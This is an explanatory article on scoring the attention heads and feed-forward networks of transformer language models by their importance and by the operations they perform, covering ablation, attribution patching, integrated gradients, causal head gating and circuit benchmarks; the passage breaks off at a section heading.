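# Component-importance analysis in large language models: scoring attention heads and feed-forward networks by what they contribute and what they do

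## What are the components of a language model, and what does it mean to score them?

Component-importance analysis is a family of methods that assign a numerical score to each part of a trained language model. The parts are usually attention heads and feed-forward networks, which make up the layers of a transformer, the design behind almost all large language models. An importance score measures how much the model's performance on a task depends on a part. An operation score measures how well the part carries out a simple, well-defined operation, such as finding an earlier occurrence of the current word and copying the word that followed it. Researchers use both scores to find where in a model an ability is located, and they also use importance scores to decide which parts they can remove. It is much less clear whether the scores can help train better models.

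### One token's way through the layers

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example. The prompt pairs the English phrase "I like dogs" with the German "ich mag Hunde", then gives "I like ducks" and leaves the German side empty. A competent model fills in "ich mag Enten". Suppose, for simplicity, that each word is one token, and that the model has produced "ich" and must now pick the next token.

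The model first looks up a vector, a list of numbers, that represents "ich". In OPT-66B, the 66-billion-parameter model that Bansal and colleagues studied, this list has 9,216 entries. The vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that position. The residual stream is a running sum to which every component adds its output. Each position in the text has its own stream, and all the streams pass through the same layers.

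A layer begins with its attention heads, which run in parallel and move information from earlier positions to the current one. Each head computes a query from the stream at "ich" and compares it with a key from every position up to and including that one, which gives a set of weights that add up to one. The head then uses these weights to average the value vectors from those positions, and adds the result to the stream at "ich". Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, separate the part of a head that determines which positions it reads from (queries and keys) from the part that determines what information it moves (values and output). For instance, a head at "ich" might put most of its weight on the "mag" of the worked pair and add a vector to the stream that makes "mag" more likely as the next token.

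The feed-forward network (FFN), which many papers call the MLP, comes next. It transforms each position separately, so it can use information from other positions only if the attention heads have already brought it in. One matrix expands the vector, to 36,864 entries in OPT-66B. A nonlinear function then acts on each entry, and a second matrix returns the result to the width of the stream. A common interpretation is that the first matrix detects patterns and the second stores what to write when each pattern appears.

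With $x^{l}$ for the state of the stream after layer $l$, the two steps are

$$x^{\text{mid}} = x^{l-1} + \sum_{h} a^{l,h}, \qquad x^{l} = x^{\text{mid}} + f^{l},$$

where $a^{l,h}$ is the output of head $h$ in layer $l$ and $f^{l}$ is the output of that layer's FFN. Details have changed since OPT. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, note that current models usually encode word order inside the attention step, where older ones added it to the starting vector, and that many use FFNs with an extra gating matrix. The additive structure is the same.

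### From the sum to a prediction

Nothing in a layer overwrites the stream; components only add to it. So the final state, after all $L$ layers, is the starting vector plus everything that any component wrote along the way:

$$x^{L} = x^{0} + \sum_{l,h} a^{l,h} + \sum_{l} f^{l}.$$

OPT-66B has 64 layers with 72 heads each, so it adds 4,608 head terms and 64 FFN terms to the starting vector. It makes sense to ask about single components because the model adds their outputs together.

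To get a prediction, the model multiplies the final state by a matrix with one column per vocabulary token. The result is one number per token, its logit. Multiplication distributes over a sum, so every component has its own share of the logit for "mag", and one can compute that share directly. The softmax function then turns logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p(t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_{v} e^{z_v}}.$$

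Reading the shares as scores involves two complications. First, adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only differences between logits are meaningful. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) therefore measures each share against the average over the vocabulary. Second, transformers rescale the stream before reading from it, by a factor that depends on the whole sum. The split into shares holds only if one treats that factor as fixed at its value in the run being analyzed.

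A larger problem is that a component's direct share of a logit leaves out its effect on later components, all of which read the stream it wrote to. Chen and colleagues also found that components in the first layer of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, had large shares on every prompt, whether or not the prompt contained the task under study. A large share therefore doesn't show that the task depends on the component, and testing for that dependence requires intervening in the model.

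### In-context learning, loss and ablation

The translation prompt is an example of in-context learning, in which a model performs a task from instructions or examples in the prompt, with no change to its weights. A prompt with a few solved examples is called a few-shot prompt. The translation prompt has one example, so it is one-shot, and it would be zero-shot if it had only an English phrase and an empty German slot. In-context learning is usually measured by few-shot accuracy, the share of correct answers on few-shot prompts. Researchers at Anthropic instead measured how much better a model predicts late tokens in a text than early ones, which is the token-loss difference. Papers use "in-context learning" for both, but a model can predict late tokens better by using the topic and style of the earlier text, even when the text sets no task. The token-loss difference could therefore be large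 in a model that is poor at few-shot problems.

Loss measures how badly the model predicts the correct tokens. For a target text of $T$ tokens it is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities that the model gave them:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} \log p(y_j \mid \text{prompt},\, y_1,\dots,y_{j-1}).$$

If the model gives "ich", "mag" and "Enten" probabilities of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.4, the loss is about 0.41. If a change to the model cuts the probability of "Enten" to 0.1, the loss rises to 0.88. Loss changes with every shift in these probabilities, while accuracy changes only when the model's answer flips between right and wrong, so loss is a more sensitive measure of the effect of a single head among thousands.

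That change is often an ablation, in which the researcher replaces a component's output with zero, its average over many texts, or another uninformative value, then runs the model again and compares the results. The component's original term drops out of the sum, and every later component recomputes its own term from the altered stream, so the measured effect includes indirect effects that a direct share misses. Pruning permanently deletes the component and its weights.

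### Two questions about the same head

An importance score measures how much a task depends on a component. For the German example, one would ablate a head and check how much worse the translations become over many sentences.

Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026), in *Translation Heads*, ran an updated version of this experiment on models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, in 20 translation directions. They corrupted the worked examples in two ways. One set of prompts had correct translations in a mixture of wrong languages, and the other had translations in the right language that were unrelated to the source sentences. They then restored each head's normal average activity in the corrupted run and measured how much the probability of the correct token recovered. Only five to ten heads stood out, fewer than 1 per cent of the total. The heads that restored the right language were mostly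 different from those that restored the right meaning.

Ablation backed this up. When Lasnier and colleagues set the top 1 per cent of "language" heads to zero in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, it could no longer keep to the target language when translating out of English, and mixed several languages within one sentence. Removing randomly chosen heads did not have this effect. Translations into English still came out in English, presumably because the model produces English by default. So even within translation, a head's importance depends on the direction.

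An operation score identifies which simple operation a part performs, and researchers usually compute it without any task. They feed the model a sequence of random tokens, repeat the sequence, and observe each head. A head does prefix matching if it attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. It copies if it raises the predicted probability of the token it attends to. A head that does both is an induction head. In the German prompt, an induction head at the second "ich" would find the first "ich", attend to the "mag" after it, and promote "mag".

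It could not do the same for "Enten", which appears nowhere in the prompt. That word has to come from another part of the model, one that connects it with "ducks". A high operation score on random tokens therefore shows what a head can do, whether or not a given translation relies on it. An importance score can establish that the translation fails without a head, but not what the head was doing.

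Some work addresses that gap by inspecting where heads attend. *Exploring the Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) plotted the attention of heads whose removal damages translation between Chinese and English. Some attend mainly to the words of the source sentence, others to cues such as the name of a language or a colon, and a third group spreads its attention evenly. These patterns are informative, but a head's output need not follow from them in any obvious way.

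A head can have a high importance score for translation without being specialized for translation. *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (2026) selected the ten heads with the strongest positive effect on translation in each of two 8-billion-parameter models. Ablating these heads also weakened the models' preference for grammatical over ungrammatical sentences in all eight languages tested.

### Where the scores come from

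Importance scores predate the transformer by almost thirty years. In the late 1980s Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization*, defined the relevance of a unit in a small neural network as the network's error without the unit minus its error with it. They wanted to understand networks as well as shrink them. One of their examples had four inputs, of which only input A was needed for a perfect answer, though two others were partly correlated with it. The network's connection weights reflected these correlations, which made the two other inputs look important too. The relevance score was high for A and almost zero for the rest.

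Pruning research took up the idea mainly to make networks smaller and faster. In *Optimal Brain Damage*, LeCun, Denker and Solla (1989) scored individual weights by using second derivatives to estimate how much the error would grow if each weight were removed. Hassibi and Stork (1992) found that this method often removed the wrong weights, and refined the estimate in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*.

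Researchers moved from scoring single weights to scoring whole attention heads in 2019, in two studies of translation models. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) put an on-off switch on every head of a trained English–French transformer, much as Mozer and Smolensky had put a coefficient on every unit. They turned off the 96 self-attention heads in the encoder (the half of the model that reads the source sentence) one at a time. Only eight of the removals made a statistically significant difference to BLEU, a 0-to-100 score for overlap with a reference translation, and four of those improved it.

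Michel and colleagues call a head redundant "given the rest of the model", so this result does not mean that 88 heads were useless. When they removed many heads together, they could remove about 20 per cent of the translation model's heads before quality dropped sharply. The figure was about 40 per cent for BERT, a language model that they had adapted to judging whether one sentence follows from another. Some layers were more sensitive to removal. Cutting the last layer of attention between the two halves of the translation model down to a single head lowered the BLEU score by at least 13.5 points, from a starting score of 36.

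Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, reported a more striking result: their English–Russian model lost only 0.15 BLEU when they pruned 38 of its 48 encoder heads. The two results are closer than they look, because Voita and colleagues pruned only encoder self-attention and kept training the encoder while a penalty switched heads off, which allowed the remaining heads to adjust. Michel and colleagues removed heads from the whole model without retraining it.

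The Russian study is a direct ancestor of present work because Voita and colleagues ranked heads by their contribution to the output and also tested the same heads for roles, using explicit thresholds. For example, they counted a head as positional if its strongest attention fell on the same relative position, in practice the previous or the next token, at least 90 per cent of the time. Other heads tracked grammatical relations such as verb and object, and one in the first layer attended to the rarest words in the sentence. Pruning removed the heads with clear positional or grammatical roles last.

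Later work mostly takes these results as evidence that trained models have spare heads. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) reproduces the effect in a simplified mathematical model of attention, where keeping roughly one head per hidden feature of the data is enough.

### What to call it

Bansal and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, applied both kinds of score to OPT-66B and found that a large share of its heads could be removed with little loss of accuracy. When Amazon Science, the company's research site, presented the study in 2023, it called the approach "architectural interpretability". The phrase is little used elsewhere and is easy to confuse with intrinsic interpretability, which means building models whose design is transparent from the start, whereas component scoring is applied to ordinary models as they are. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language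 Models*, by Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), surveys intrinsic interpretability.

Most of this work is now called mechanistic interpretability, and Zhang and colleagues treat heads and FFNs as standard objects of that field. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, introduced the term in 2020 for research on image models. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) distinguishes four current meanings, two of which concern communities of researchers. Of the two technical meanings, the broad one covers any study of a model's internals, and the narrow one requires a claim about causes. Importance scores from ablation arguably fit the narrow meaning because they come from an intervention. An operation score based on attention patterns on random tokens fits only the broad meaning, at least until someone removes the head and checks the effect.

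## How is a component's contribution to a task measured?

The most direct way to find out whether a task depends on a component is to remove the component and test the model again, but this is slow. Most other importance scores are predictions of that test's result, made without running it, and they can be badly wrong.

### Removing one component at a time

Bansal and colleagues define the importance of a component $C$ for a dataset $D$ as

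$$I_C(D) = P_{M}(D) - P_{M \setminus C}(D),$$

where $P$ is a measure of performance such as accuracy, $M$ is the full model and $M \setminus C$ is the model without the component. If accuracy falls from 80 to 74 per cent, the score is 6 percentage points. A score of zero means that the model does equally well without the component, and a negative score means that it does better. When a researcher uses loss in place of accuracy, the two terms swap places, because a higher loss is worse.

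The sign of a component's score also depends on what counts as performance. Li and Janson's *Optimal ablation for interpretability* compares the ablated model's predictions with the original model's rather than with the correct answers. If a head pushes a model towards wrong answers, removing it raises accuracy, so its accuracy score is negative. But removing it also changes the predictions, so its score on Li and Janson's measure is positive. The accuracy score suits someone who wants a better or smaller model, while Li and Janson's measure suits someone who wants to explain what the model does, including its mistakes.

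Removing a component changes the input to every later one, so the researcher has to run the model on the whole dataset again for each removal. Scoring $K$ components therefore takes $K$ evaluations, plus one of the intact model. Bansal and colleagues did this for the 64 FFNs of OPT-66B. Removing each of its 4,608 heads in turn would have taken 193,536 evaluations across 14 tasks and three prompt formats (zero, one or five solved examples), so they used a gradient estimate for the heads instead.

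### What to put in the component's place

When a researcher removes a component, later layers still receive a sum at every position, so the researcher has to choose what to add in place of the component's output. Zero is the simplest choice, but the later components were trained on a stream that included the usual output, and its absence may disrupt them for reasons that have little to do with the task. Li and Janson separate two kinds of damage, deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information about the current prompt, and only this damage shows what the component was contributing. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement itself, either because the model now treats the prompt as a different one or because the stream enters a state that never occurred in training.

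A common test case is the indirect-object task, in which the model should complete a prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". Replacing a head's output with its average over many such prompts measures how much the task depends on that output varying from one prompt to the next. The average keeps the part of the output that is the same across prompts, but it may not resemble any output the head actually produces. The head's output on another randomly chosen prompt is realistic, but it may conflict with the prompt the rest of the model is processing.

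Researchers can reduce the contradiction by taking the replacement from a counterfactual prompt, which differs from the original only in the detail under study, such as the names. The result then measures how much the answer depends on information about the names that passes through this head. This kind of replacement is usually called activation patching. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB*, a benchmark for such methods, that the choice of counterfactual largely defines the task. If a researcher swaps one of the names for a random one, the experiment tests whether the model prefers the right name to a random name, rather than whether it produces the right name.

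Someone has to design these prompt pairs for each task, and for broad behaviours there may be no suitable pairs. Optimal ablation does without them. Li and Janson replace the component's output with the constant that does the least damage on average,

$$a^{*} = \arg\min_{a}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\mathcal{L}\big(M(x;a),\, M(x)\big)\big],$$

where $M(x;a)$ is the model's prediction when the component outputs $a$ whatever the prompt. A constant carries no information about the current prompt, so the remaining question is how well the model could do without the information that the component supplies.

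No replacement that ignores the prompt can produce a lower average loss than the optimal value $a^{*}$. Let $g(a)$ be the average loss when the component's output is replaced with $a$, so that $g(a^{*})$ is the minimum. A replacement that ignores the prompt is either a fixed value, such as zero or the mean, or a random draw from several values, such as the component's output on a random prompt. A fixed value gives a loss of $g(a)$ and a random draw gives an average of the $g(a)$, so neither can go below $g(a^{*})$. If one of these replacements gives the component a higher score than the optimal value does, the difference must be spoofing.

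On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, that excess made up most of the score. For the median component, the optimal-ablation score was 11 per cent of the zero-ablation score, 18 per cent of the random-prompt score and 33 per cent of the mean-ablation score. The ranking of components also depended on the method. Li and Janson compared each ranking with the one from counterfactual replacement and found a rank correlation of 0.91 for optimal ablation, 0.83 for both mean and random-prompt ablation, and 0.59 for zero ablation. On this evidence, zero ablation is a poor default for explaining a model, although it matches what pruning does.

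Optimal ablation takes a lot of compute. Li and Janson found each constant by gradient descent, in addition to running the evaluations that any removal requires. Mueller and colleagues had to leave both full optimal ablation and exact activation patching out of their tests on larger models.

### Estimating the effect from a slope

A gradient gives a cheap forecast. Let $a$ be the output of a head and $\mathcal{L}(a)$ the loss as a function of that output, with everything else about the prompt fixed. For a small change $\delta$, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

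$$\mathcal{L}(a+\delta) \approx \mathcal{L}(a) + \delta \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a}.$$

Removing the head means changing its output by $\delta = -a$, so

$$\mathcal{L}(0) - \mathcal{L}(a) \approx -\,a \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a}.$$

The forecast for a head is its output times the gradient, with a minus sign. One ordinary run of the model, the forward pass, computes every head's output. The backward pass, which training also uses, then computes the gradient for every head. It works from the loss back through the layers, using the gradients at each layer to compute those of the layer before. Each head then needs only one multiplication and sum, so scoring 4,608 heads on a prompt takes the same two passes as scoring one.

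Bansal and colleagues used the version

$$I_h(D) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left|\,A^{h} \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(y \mid x)}{\partial A^{h}}\right|,$$

where $A^{h}$ is the head's output over the prompt $x$ and the answer $y$. For a ranking across several tasks, they averaged a head's scores over the tasks.

The absolute value discards the sign, so a head that harms the task can score as high as one that helps. Pruning the lowest-ranked heads will therefore keep the harmful ones. Because the absolute value comes before the average, opposite effects on different prompts add up when they should cancel. A head that lowers the loss by 0.1 on half of the prompts and raises it by 0.1 on the other half has no net effect, but it scores 0.1 if the estimates are accurate.

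They are often inaccurate, as a one-number example shows. Let $a$ be the amount by which a component raises the logit of the right answer above that of the only alternative, and suppose that nothing else in the model favours either answer. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(a) = \ln(1+e^{-a}).$$

At $a = 4$, the model gives the right answer a probability of 98.2 per cent, and the loss is 0.018. Removing the component lowers the probability to 50 per cent and raises the loss to 0.693, an increase of 0.675. The slope of the loss with respect to $a$ is $-1/(1+e^{a})$, which is $-0.018$ at $a = 4$. Output times gradient therefore predicts an increase of $4 \times 0.018 = 0.072$, about a tenth of the actual increase.

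The estimate fails because the curve is flat at $a=4$. The model is nearly certain of its answer there, so a small change in the component hardly affects the loss. The steep part of the curve lies closer to zero. A component can therefore look unimportant because it makes the model so certain. Using the slope at $a=0$ instead would also fail, because that slope is $-0.5$, which gives an estimate of 2.0, about three times too high.

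What does help is to add up the slope along the whole way from 0 to 4:

$$\mathcal{L}(0)-\mathcal{L}(4) = \int_0^4 \frac{da}{1+e^{a}} = \Big[a - \ln(1+e^{a})\Big]_0^4 = 0.675.$$

This is the idea of integrated gradients. For an output $a$ and a replacement $\tilde a$, each with entries $k$, the method computes

$$\sum_k (a-\tilde a)_k \int_0^1 \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}\big(\tilde a + \alpha(a-\tilde a)\big)}{\partial a_k}\, d\alpha \;=\; \mathcal{L}(a) - \mathcal{L}(\tilde a),$$

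which is the removal effect with its sign reversed. As the survey by Zhang and colleagues notes, the entries add up to the true difference. In practice one evaluates the gradient at a few points along the path. Five evenly spaced points, each in the middle of its interval, give 0.669 in the example.

Multiplication causes a different error in gradient estimates when both factors depend on the same input. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an input of 3 that produces a query of 12 and a key of 15, whose product is 180. Setting the input to zero lowers the product by 180, but the gradient estimate is 360 because it counts the input once through the query and again through the key.

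### Attribution patching

Output times gradient approximates replacement with zero. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda introduced in 2023, approximates replacement with the output $a'$ from a counterfactual prompt:

$$\hat\Delta = \frac{\partial m}{\partial a} \cdot (a' - a).$$

Here $m$ is the quantity the researcher wants to explain, often the logit difference between the right answer and a wrong one. The method requires a forward pass on each of the two prompts and one backward pass, and it keeps the sign of each component's contribution.

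*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared attribution patching with exact patching on 14 combinations of model and task, using models of 124 million to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was 15 to 22 per cent of the range of true effects on the indirect-object task and 42 to 69 per cent on factual recall. Model size made little obvious difference. The gap between the tasks may come from how the prompts were changed, because Zhang and Wang swapped names in the indirect-object prompts but put a random token into the factual ones, which is a less natural change.

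Most of the error came from the way the rest of the network responds to the change. One might expect a neuron's own activation function to be the culprit, but the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times larger, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Zhang and Wang therefore add the next term of the Taylor expansion, with $\delta = a'-a$:

$$\hat\Delta_2 = \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta,$$

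where $H$ holds the second derivatives of $m$ with respect to the component's output. Computing the extra term takes one more backward pass. In the one-number example it raises the estimate from 0.072 to 0.213, which is better but still less than a third of the truth. If one divides the path into five steps and applies the correction at each, the estimate is 0.650.

The results on real models were similarly uneven. For Llama-3.1-8B on the indirect-object task, the error fell from 20 per cent to 8 per cent with one step and to under 4 per cent with five. On factual recall in the same model, it fell only from 53 to 49 per cent. In the smaller Pythia-410M, the single-step correction overshot and more than doubled the error on the indirect-object task. Integrated gradients with ten steps did no better on facts, with an error of 64 per cent in Pythia-410M. This is odd, because integrating along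 the whole path should recover the exact effect. Either ten steps are far too few for these prompts, or the estimates differ from the measurements for some other reason.

A large ratio of the second term to the first is a sign that the estimate may be unreliable. The ratio is about 2 in the one-number example, where the estimate is off by a factor of nine. Zhang and Wang suggest distrusting any estimate with a ratio above 0.3. In Pythia-410M, this rule flagged 89 per cent of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36 per cent of the estimates it flagged had errors that large. The rule correctly flagged a head in layer 4 of GPT-2 small that detects repeated names, which had a ratio of 1.32. This head ranks seventh by exact patching but only 27th by attribution patching. The correction moved it up to 12th.

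Measuring a head exactly on one prompt takes a single forward pass, so exact measurement is an obvious alternative to a correction that needs extra backward passes for each head. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found that four components in GPT-2 accounted for 80 per cent of the error, that a component's error tended to recur from prompt to prompt, and that many errors within one prompt had the same sign. They measure a small sample of components exactly, drawn from across the range of estimated effects, and shift the estimate for every unmeasured component by the sample's median error. They use the remaining budget for exact measurements of the components with the largest estimates.

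For FFN neurons in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model, this lowered the average error by 17 to 26 per cent, compared with spending the same computing time only on the largest estimates. The gain was 14 to 18 per cent in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, where 1 per cent of the neurons were measured. The sample has to be representative, because using the errors of the top-ranked components to shift the estimates for the rest made accuracy worse in eight of nine settings. Corrections learned on some prompts and applied to others were riskier, because they cut the error in average effects by 75 to 79 per cent for factual recall but raised it by 52 per cent for attention heads in one model on the indirect-object task.

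Integrated gradients also has forms that need less compute. Following each head's own path takes several passes per head, which Zhang and Wang put at about 25 GPU-days per task for models of 8 billion parameters or more. Most researchers instead use one path for all components, moving the input gradually from one prompt to the other, typically in five steps, and averaging each component's gradient over the steps. Another version moves the activations layer by layer, which multiplies the compute by the number of layers. Both versions reduce the flat-curve problem, but neither guarantees the exact effect of changing one component alone.

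### Direct logit attribution

The cheapest of the scores in common use needs no gradient and no intervention. It is a component's direct share of the logit of a token $w$, which one gets by multiplying the component's output $f^{c}(x)$ at the last position by the column for $w$ in the final matrix:

$$\text{DLA}_c(w) = f^{c}(x) \cdot W_U[:,w].$$

Ferrando and colleagues recommend a contrastive form where there are two candidate answers. One subtracts the contribution to the wrong answer $o$ from the contribution to the right one:

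$$\text{DLA}_c(w) - \text{DLA}_c(o) = f^{c}(x)\cdot\big(W_U[:,w]-W_U[:,o]\big).$$

A positive value means that the component favours the right answer. One forward pass provides the scores for all components. An FFN's score can be broken down into a sum over its neurons, and a head's score into a sum over the positions it reads from.

This share leaves out a component's effects through later components, which can be decisive. In the German translation prompt, suppose that a head in a middle layer brings information about "ducks" to the last position, and a later FFN responds by adding a vector that promotes "Enten". The FFN gets a high score. The head may score near zero because its own vector need not resemble "Enten", even though the translation fails without it. Conversely, a head with a large direct contribution may be dispensable because another would take over if it were removed.

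A low score is weak evidence that a component is unimportant. The score is more useful for finding the last stage of a computation. To trace earlier stages, researchers use path patching, which changes a component's output only along chosen routes to later components. This separates direct from indirect effects but requires new runs of the model for each route.

An even simpler score is the size of a component's output or activation. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues treat it only as a first screen, because a later layer may cancel a large output.

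### Learned gates

All the scores so far change one component at a time, or estimate the effect of doing so. A gate makes it possible to vary many together. It is a number $g$ between 0 and 1 that multiplies a head's output. Output times gradient is in fact the slope of the loss with respect to a gate that is fully open:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(g\,a)}{\partial g}\bigg|_{g=1} = a\cdot\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a}.$$

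A learned gate goes further than this slope, because an optimizer actually moves the gates and settles on a combination.

Voita and colleagues used gates of this kind to prune their translation model in 2019, but they trained the model at the same time. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, keep the model's weights fixed and train only the gates, one for each head. They minimize

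$$-\sum_{(x,y)} \log p(y \mid x; G) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{l,h} \sigma^{-1}(G_{l,h}),$$

where $G_{l,h}$ is the gate of head $h$ in layer $l$ and $\sigma^{-1}$ is a function that increases with the gate (the inverse of the sigmoid, clipped so that it never dominates the first term).

The second term deals with an ambiguity. If a head has no effect on the task, nothing in the first term moves its gate, and a gate that stays open looks the same as one that has to be open. Nam and colleagues first fit the gates with $\lambda = 0$, then continue from there twice. A positive $\lambda$ pushes the gates open and gives values $G^{+}$, and a negative $\lambda$ pushes them shut and gives $G^{-}$. They classify heads by comparing the two:

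- A facilitating head stays open even under pressure to close. Its score is $G^{-}$.
- An interfering head stays shut even under pressure to open. Its score is $1-G^{+}$.
- An irrelevant head goes whichever way the pressure pushes it. Its score is $G^{+}(1-G^{-})$.

For example, a head with $G^{+}=0.9$ and $G^{-}=0.1$ has an irrelevance score of 0.81. Fitting takes minutes, and the method works on any text with a target answer, including long worked solutions in mathematics, for which counterfactual prompts are hard to write.

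Nam and colleagues applied the method to four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. In tasks on syntax and common sense, about 64 per cent of the heads had an irrelevance score of at least 0.5, and about a quarter had a facilitation score that high. In mathematics, 53 per cent of the heads were facilitating. These proportions were nearly the same in all four models.

The labels of individual heads were much less stable. Nam and colleagues repeated the fits with ten random seeds, and 84 per cent of heads were labelled facilitating or interfering in at least one fit. For syntax, at most 1.5 per cent of any model's heads were facilitating in all ten. The share was higher for mathematics, at 18 to 38 per cent. They interpret this to mean that a model contains many overlapping sets of heads, each sufficient for the task, and that fits with different seeds find different sets. If so, one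 fit identifies one sufficient set, and a head's label depends on which other heads are active.

The ablation results matched the labels. Removing facilitating heads lowered the probability of the correct text, removing irrelevant ones hardly changed it, and removing interfering ones raised it. But Nam and colleagues ran these tests with the other gates at their fitted values $G^{+}$, so the results do not establish what each head would do in the unmodified model.

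### Benchmarks

Until recently, researchers usually tested a new scoring method on tasks and measures they chose themselves. Mueller and colleagues built their benchmark so that scoring methods could be compared directly. It covers the indirect-object task, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions, in four models from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B.

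The benchmark evaluates circuits, which are sets of components and connections that are supposed to carry out a task. A connection, or edge, runs from the output of one component to the input of a later one. The researcher scores all connections, keeps the top 0.1 per cent, and replaces the rest with their values on a counterfactual prompt. With $m$ for the logit difference, the faithfulness of the circuit is

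$$f = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing kept})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{nothing kept})}.$$

Repeating the test for larger circuits gives two summary measures. Circuit-model distance is the average gap between $f$ and 1 over all sizes, so 0 is perfect. The circuit performance ratio is the average of $f$ over the same sizes. It can exceed 1, because a circuit that leaves out harmful connections may favour the right answer more strongly than the full model does.

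Random scores gave distances of about 0.7. Attribution patching of connections with counterfactual prompts gave 0.01 to 0.18, depending on the model and task, and the version that integrates gradients along the input gave 0.00 to 0.22. The integrated version was the best overall on both measures, though its lead on distance was small. Mueller and colleagues also tested a learned mask, which switches connections on and off in combination. It did about as well in the two small models where it fitted into memory, except on multiple-choice questions.

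Exact patching of each connection did not always beat the methods that approximate it with less compute. It did best on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, with a distance of 0.02 (lower is better), but in the smallest Qwen model its distance on the same task was 0.49, against 0.02 for integrated gradients. Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to contain a known circuit, and there exact patching ranked the true connections worse than random scores did. One possible reason is that they had only enough compute to run it on fewer examples. Another is that the exact effects of single changes may not reliably predict the effect of removing thousands of connections at once.

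Scores for whole components did badly, with distances of roughly 0.2 to 0.7, partly because the benchmark counts all of a component's outgoing connections. A circuit made of whole heads and FFNs can therefore never be as small as one made of selected connections. The result is weak evidence of how well these scores rank heads against each other.

Results improved in a follow-up competition, described in Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*. The highest performance ratios in the small models mostly came from an ensemble that averaged three kinds of attribution patching with a learned mask. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, the ensemble reached a ratio of 2.43, compared with 1.85 for integrated gradients alone. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, noticed that many connections have a positive score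 on some examples and a negative one on others, so they recomputed the scores on resampled data and dropped connections whose sign was unstable. This matched or slightly improved on the best distances in several cases, but it did worse than plain attribution patching on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1-8B, with a distance of 0.45 compared with 0.09.

GIM, a method from Edin and colleagues, reached a higher average performance ratio than integrated gradients (2.13 against 1.56) by changing how gradients pass through the network. It was no better on circuit-model distance. When two positions supply a head with the same information, suppressing one only shifts attention to the other. Each position therefore has a gradient near zero, even though the head needs one of them. GIM flattens the attention weights during the backward pass, which brings the estimate closer to the effect of suppressing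 both. It also halves gradients at multiplications to prevent the double counting in the query-and-key example.

Zhang and Wang also tested GIM and found it less accurate than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. The two findings are compatible because Zhang and Wang compared the estimates with the effect of changing one head alone, whereas GIM is designed to estimate the effect of changing several things together, which is closer to what a circuit benchmark tests. Methods therefore need to be ranked separately for each purpose.

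The errors in the table below look worse than the benchmark results because choosing which components to keep requires only a roughly correct ranking. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, attribution patching was off by 18 per cent on the top heads but still identified 19 of the 20 most important ones. Estimates that take little compute are usually good enough for making a shortlist. A researcher reporting how much a particular head contributes should measure it directly and state what replaced the head.

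| Method | Cost | What it measures | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct removal or exact patching | One evaluation of the dataset per component | Total effect of one component, including effects through later ones | None for the chosen replacement, but spoofing can dominate: the median zero-ablation score was nine times the optimal one (Li and Janson) |
| Optimal ablation | As above, plus gradient descent to find each constant | Loss of the information that the component supplies | Least spoofing of any replacement that ignores the prompt |
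| Output times gradient | One forward and one backward pass per prompt for all components | Local estimate of replacement with zero | Large where the curve is flat: 0.072 for a true 0.675 in the example |
| Attribution patching | Two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt pair | Local estimate of replacement with a counterfactual output | 7 to 69 per cent on the five most important components (Zhang and Wang) |
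| Integrated gradients, one path per head | Ten backward passes per head and prompt | Effect of the same replacement, summed along the path | 3 to 64 per cent on the same measure, in models up to 2 billion parameters |
| Direct logit attribution | One forward pass per prompt | Direct contribution to the answer's logit | Misses all indirect effects, with no limit on the size of the omission |
| Causal head gating | Three fits of one number per head, with the weights fixed | Contribution alongside a particular set of other heads | Labels vary with the random seed: 84 per cent of heads mattered in at least one of ten (Nam and colleagues) |

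## How is a component scored by the operation it performs?

An operation score requires an exact definition of the operation and an input on which the operation helps with prediction. The score measures how closely each head follows the definition. Nearly all such scores are for attention heads, because most definitions depend on where a component attends, and a feed-forward network does not attend to anything.

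### Why researchers use random tokens

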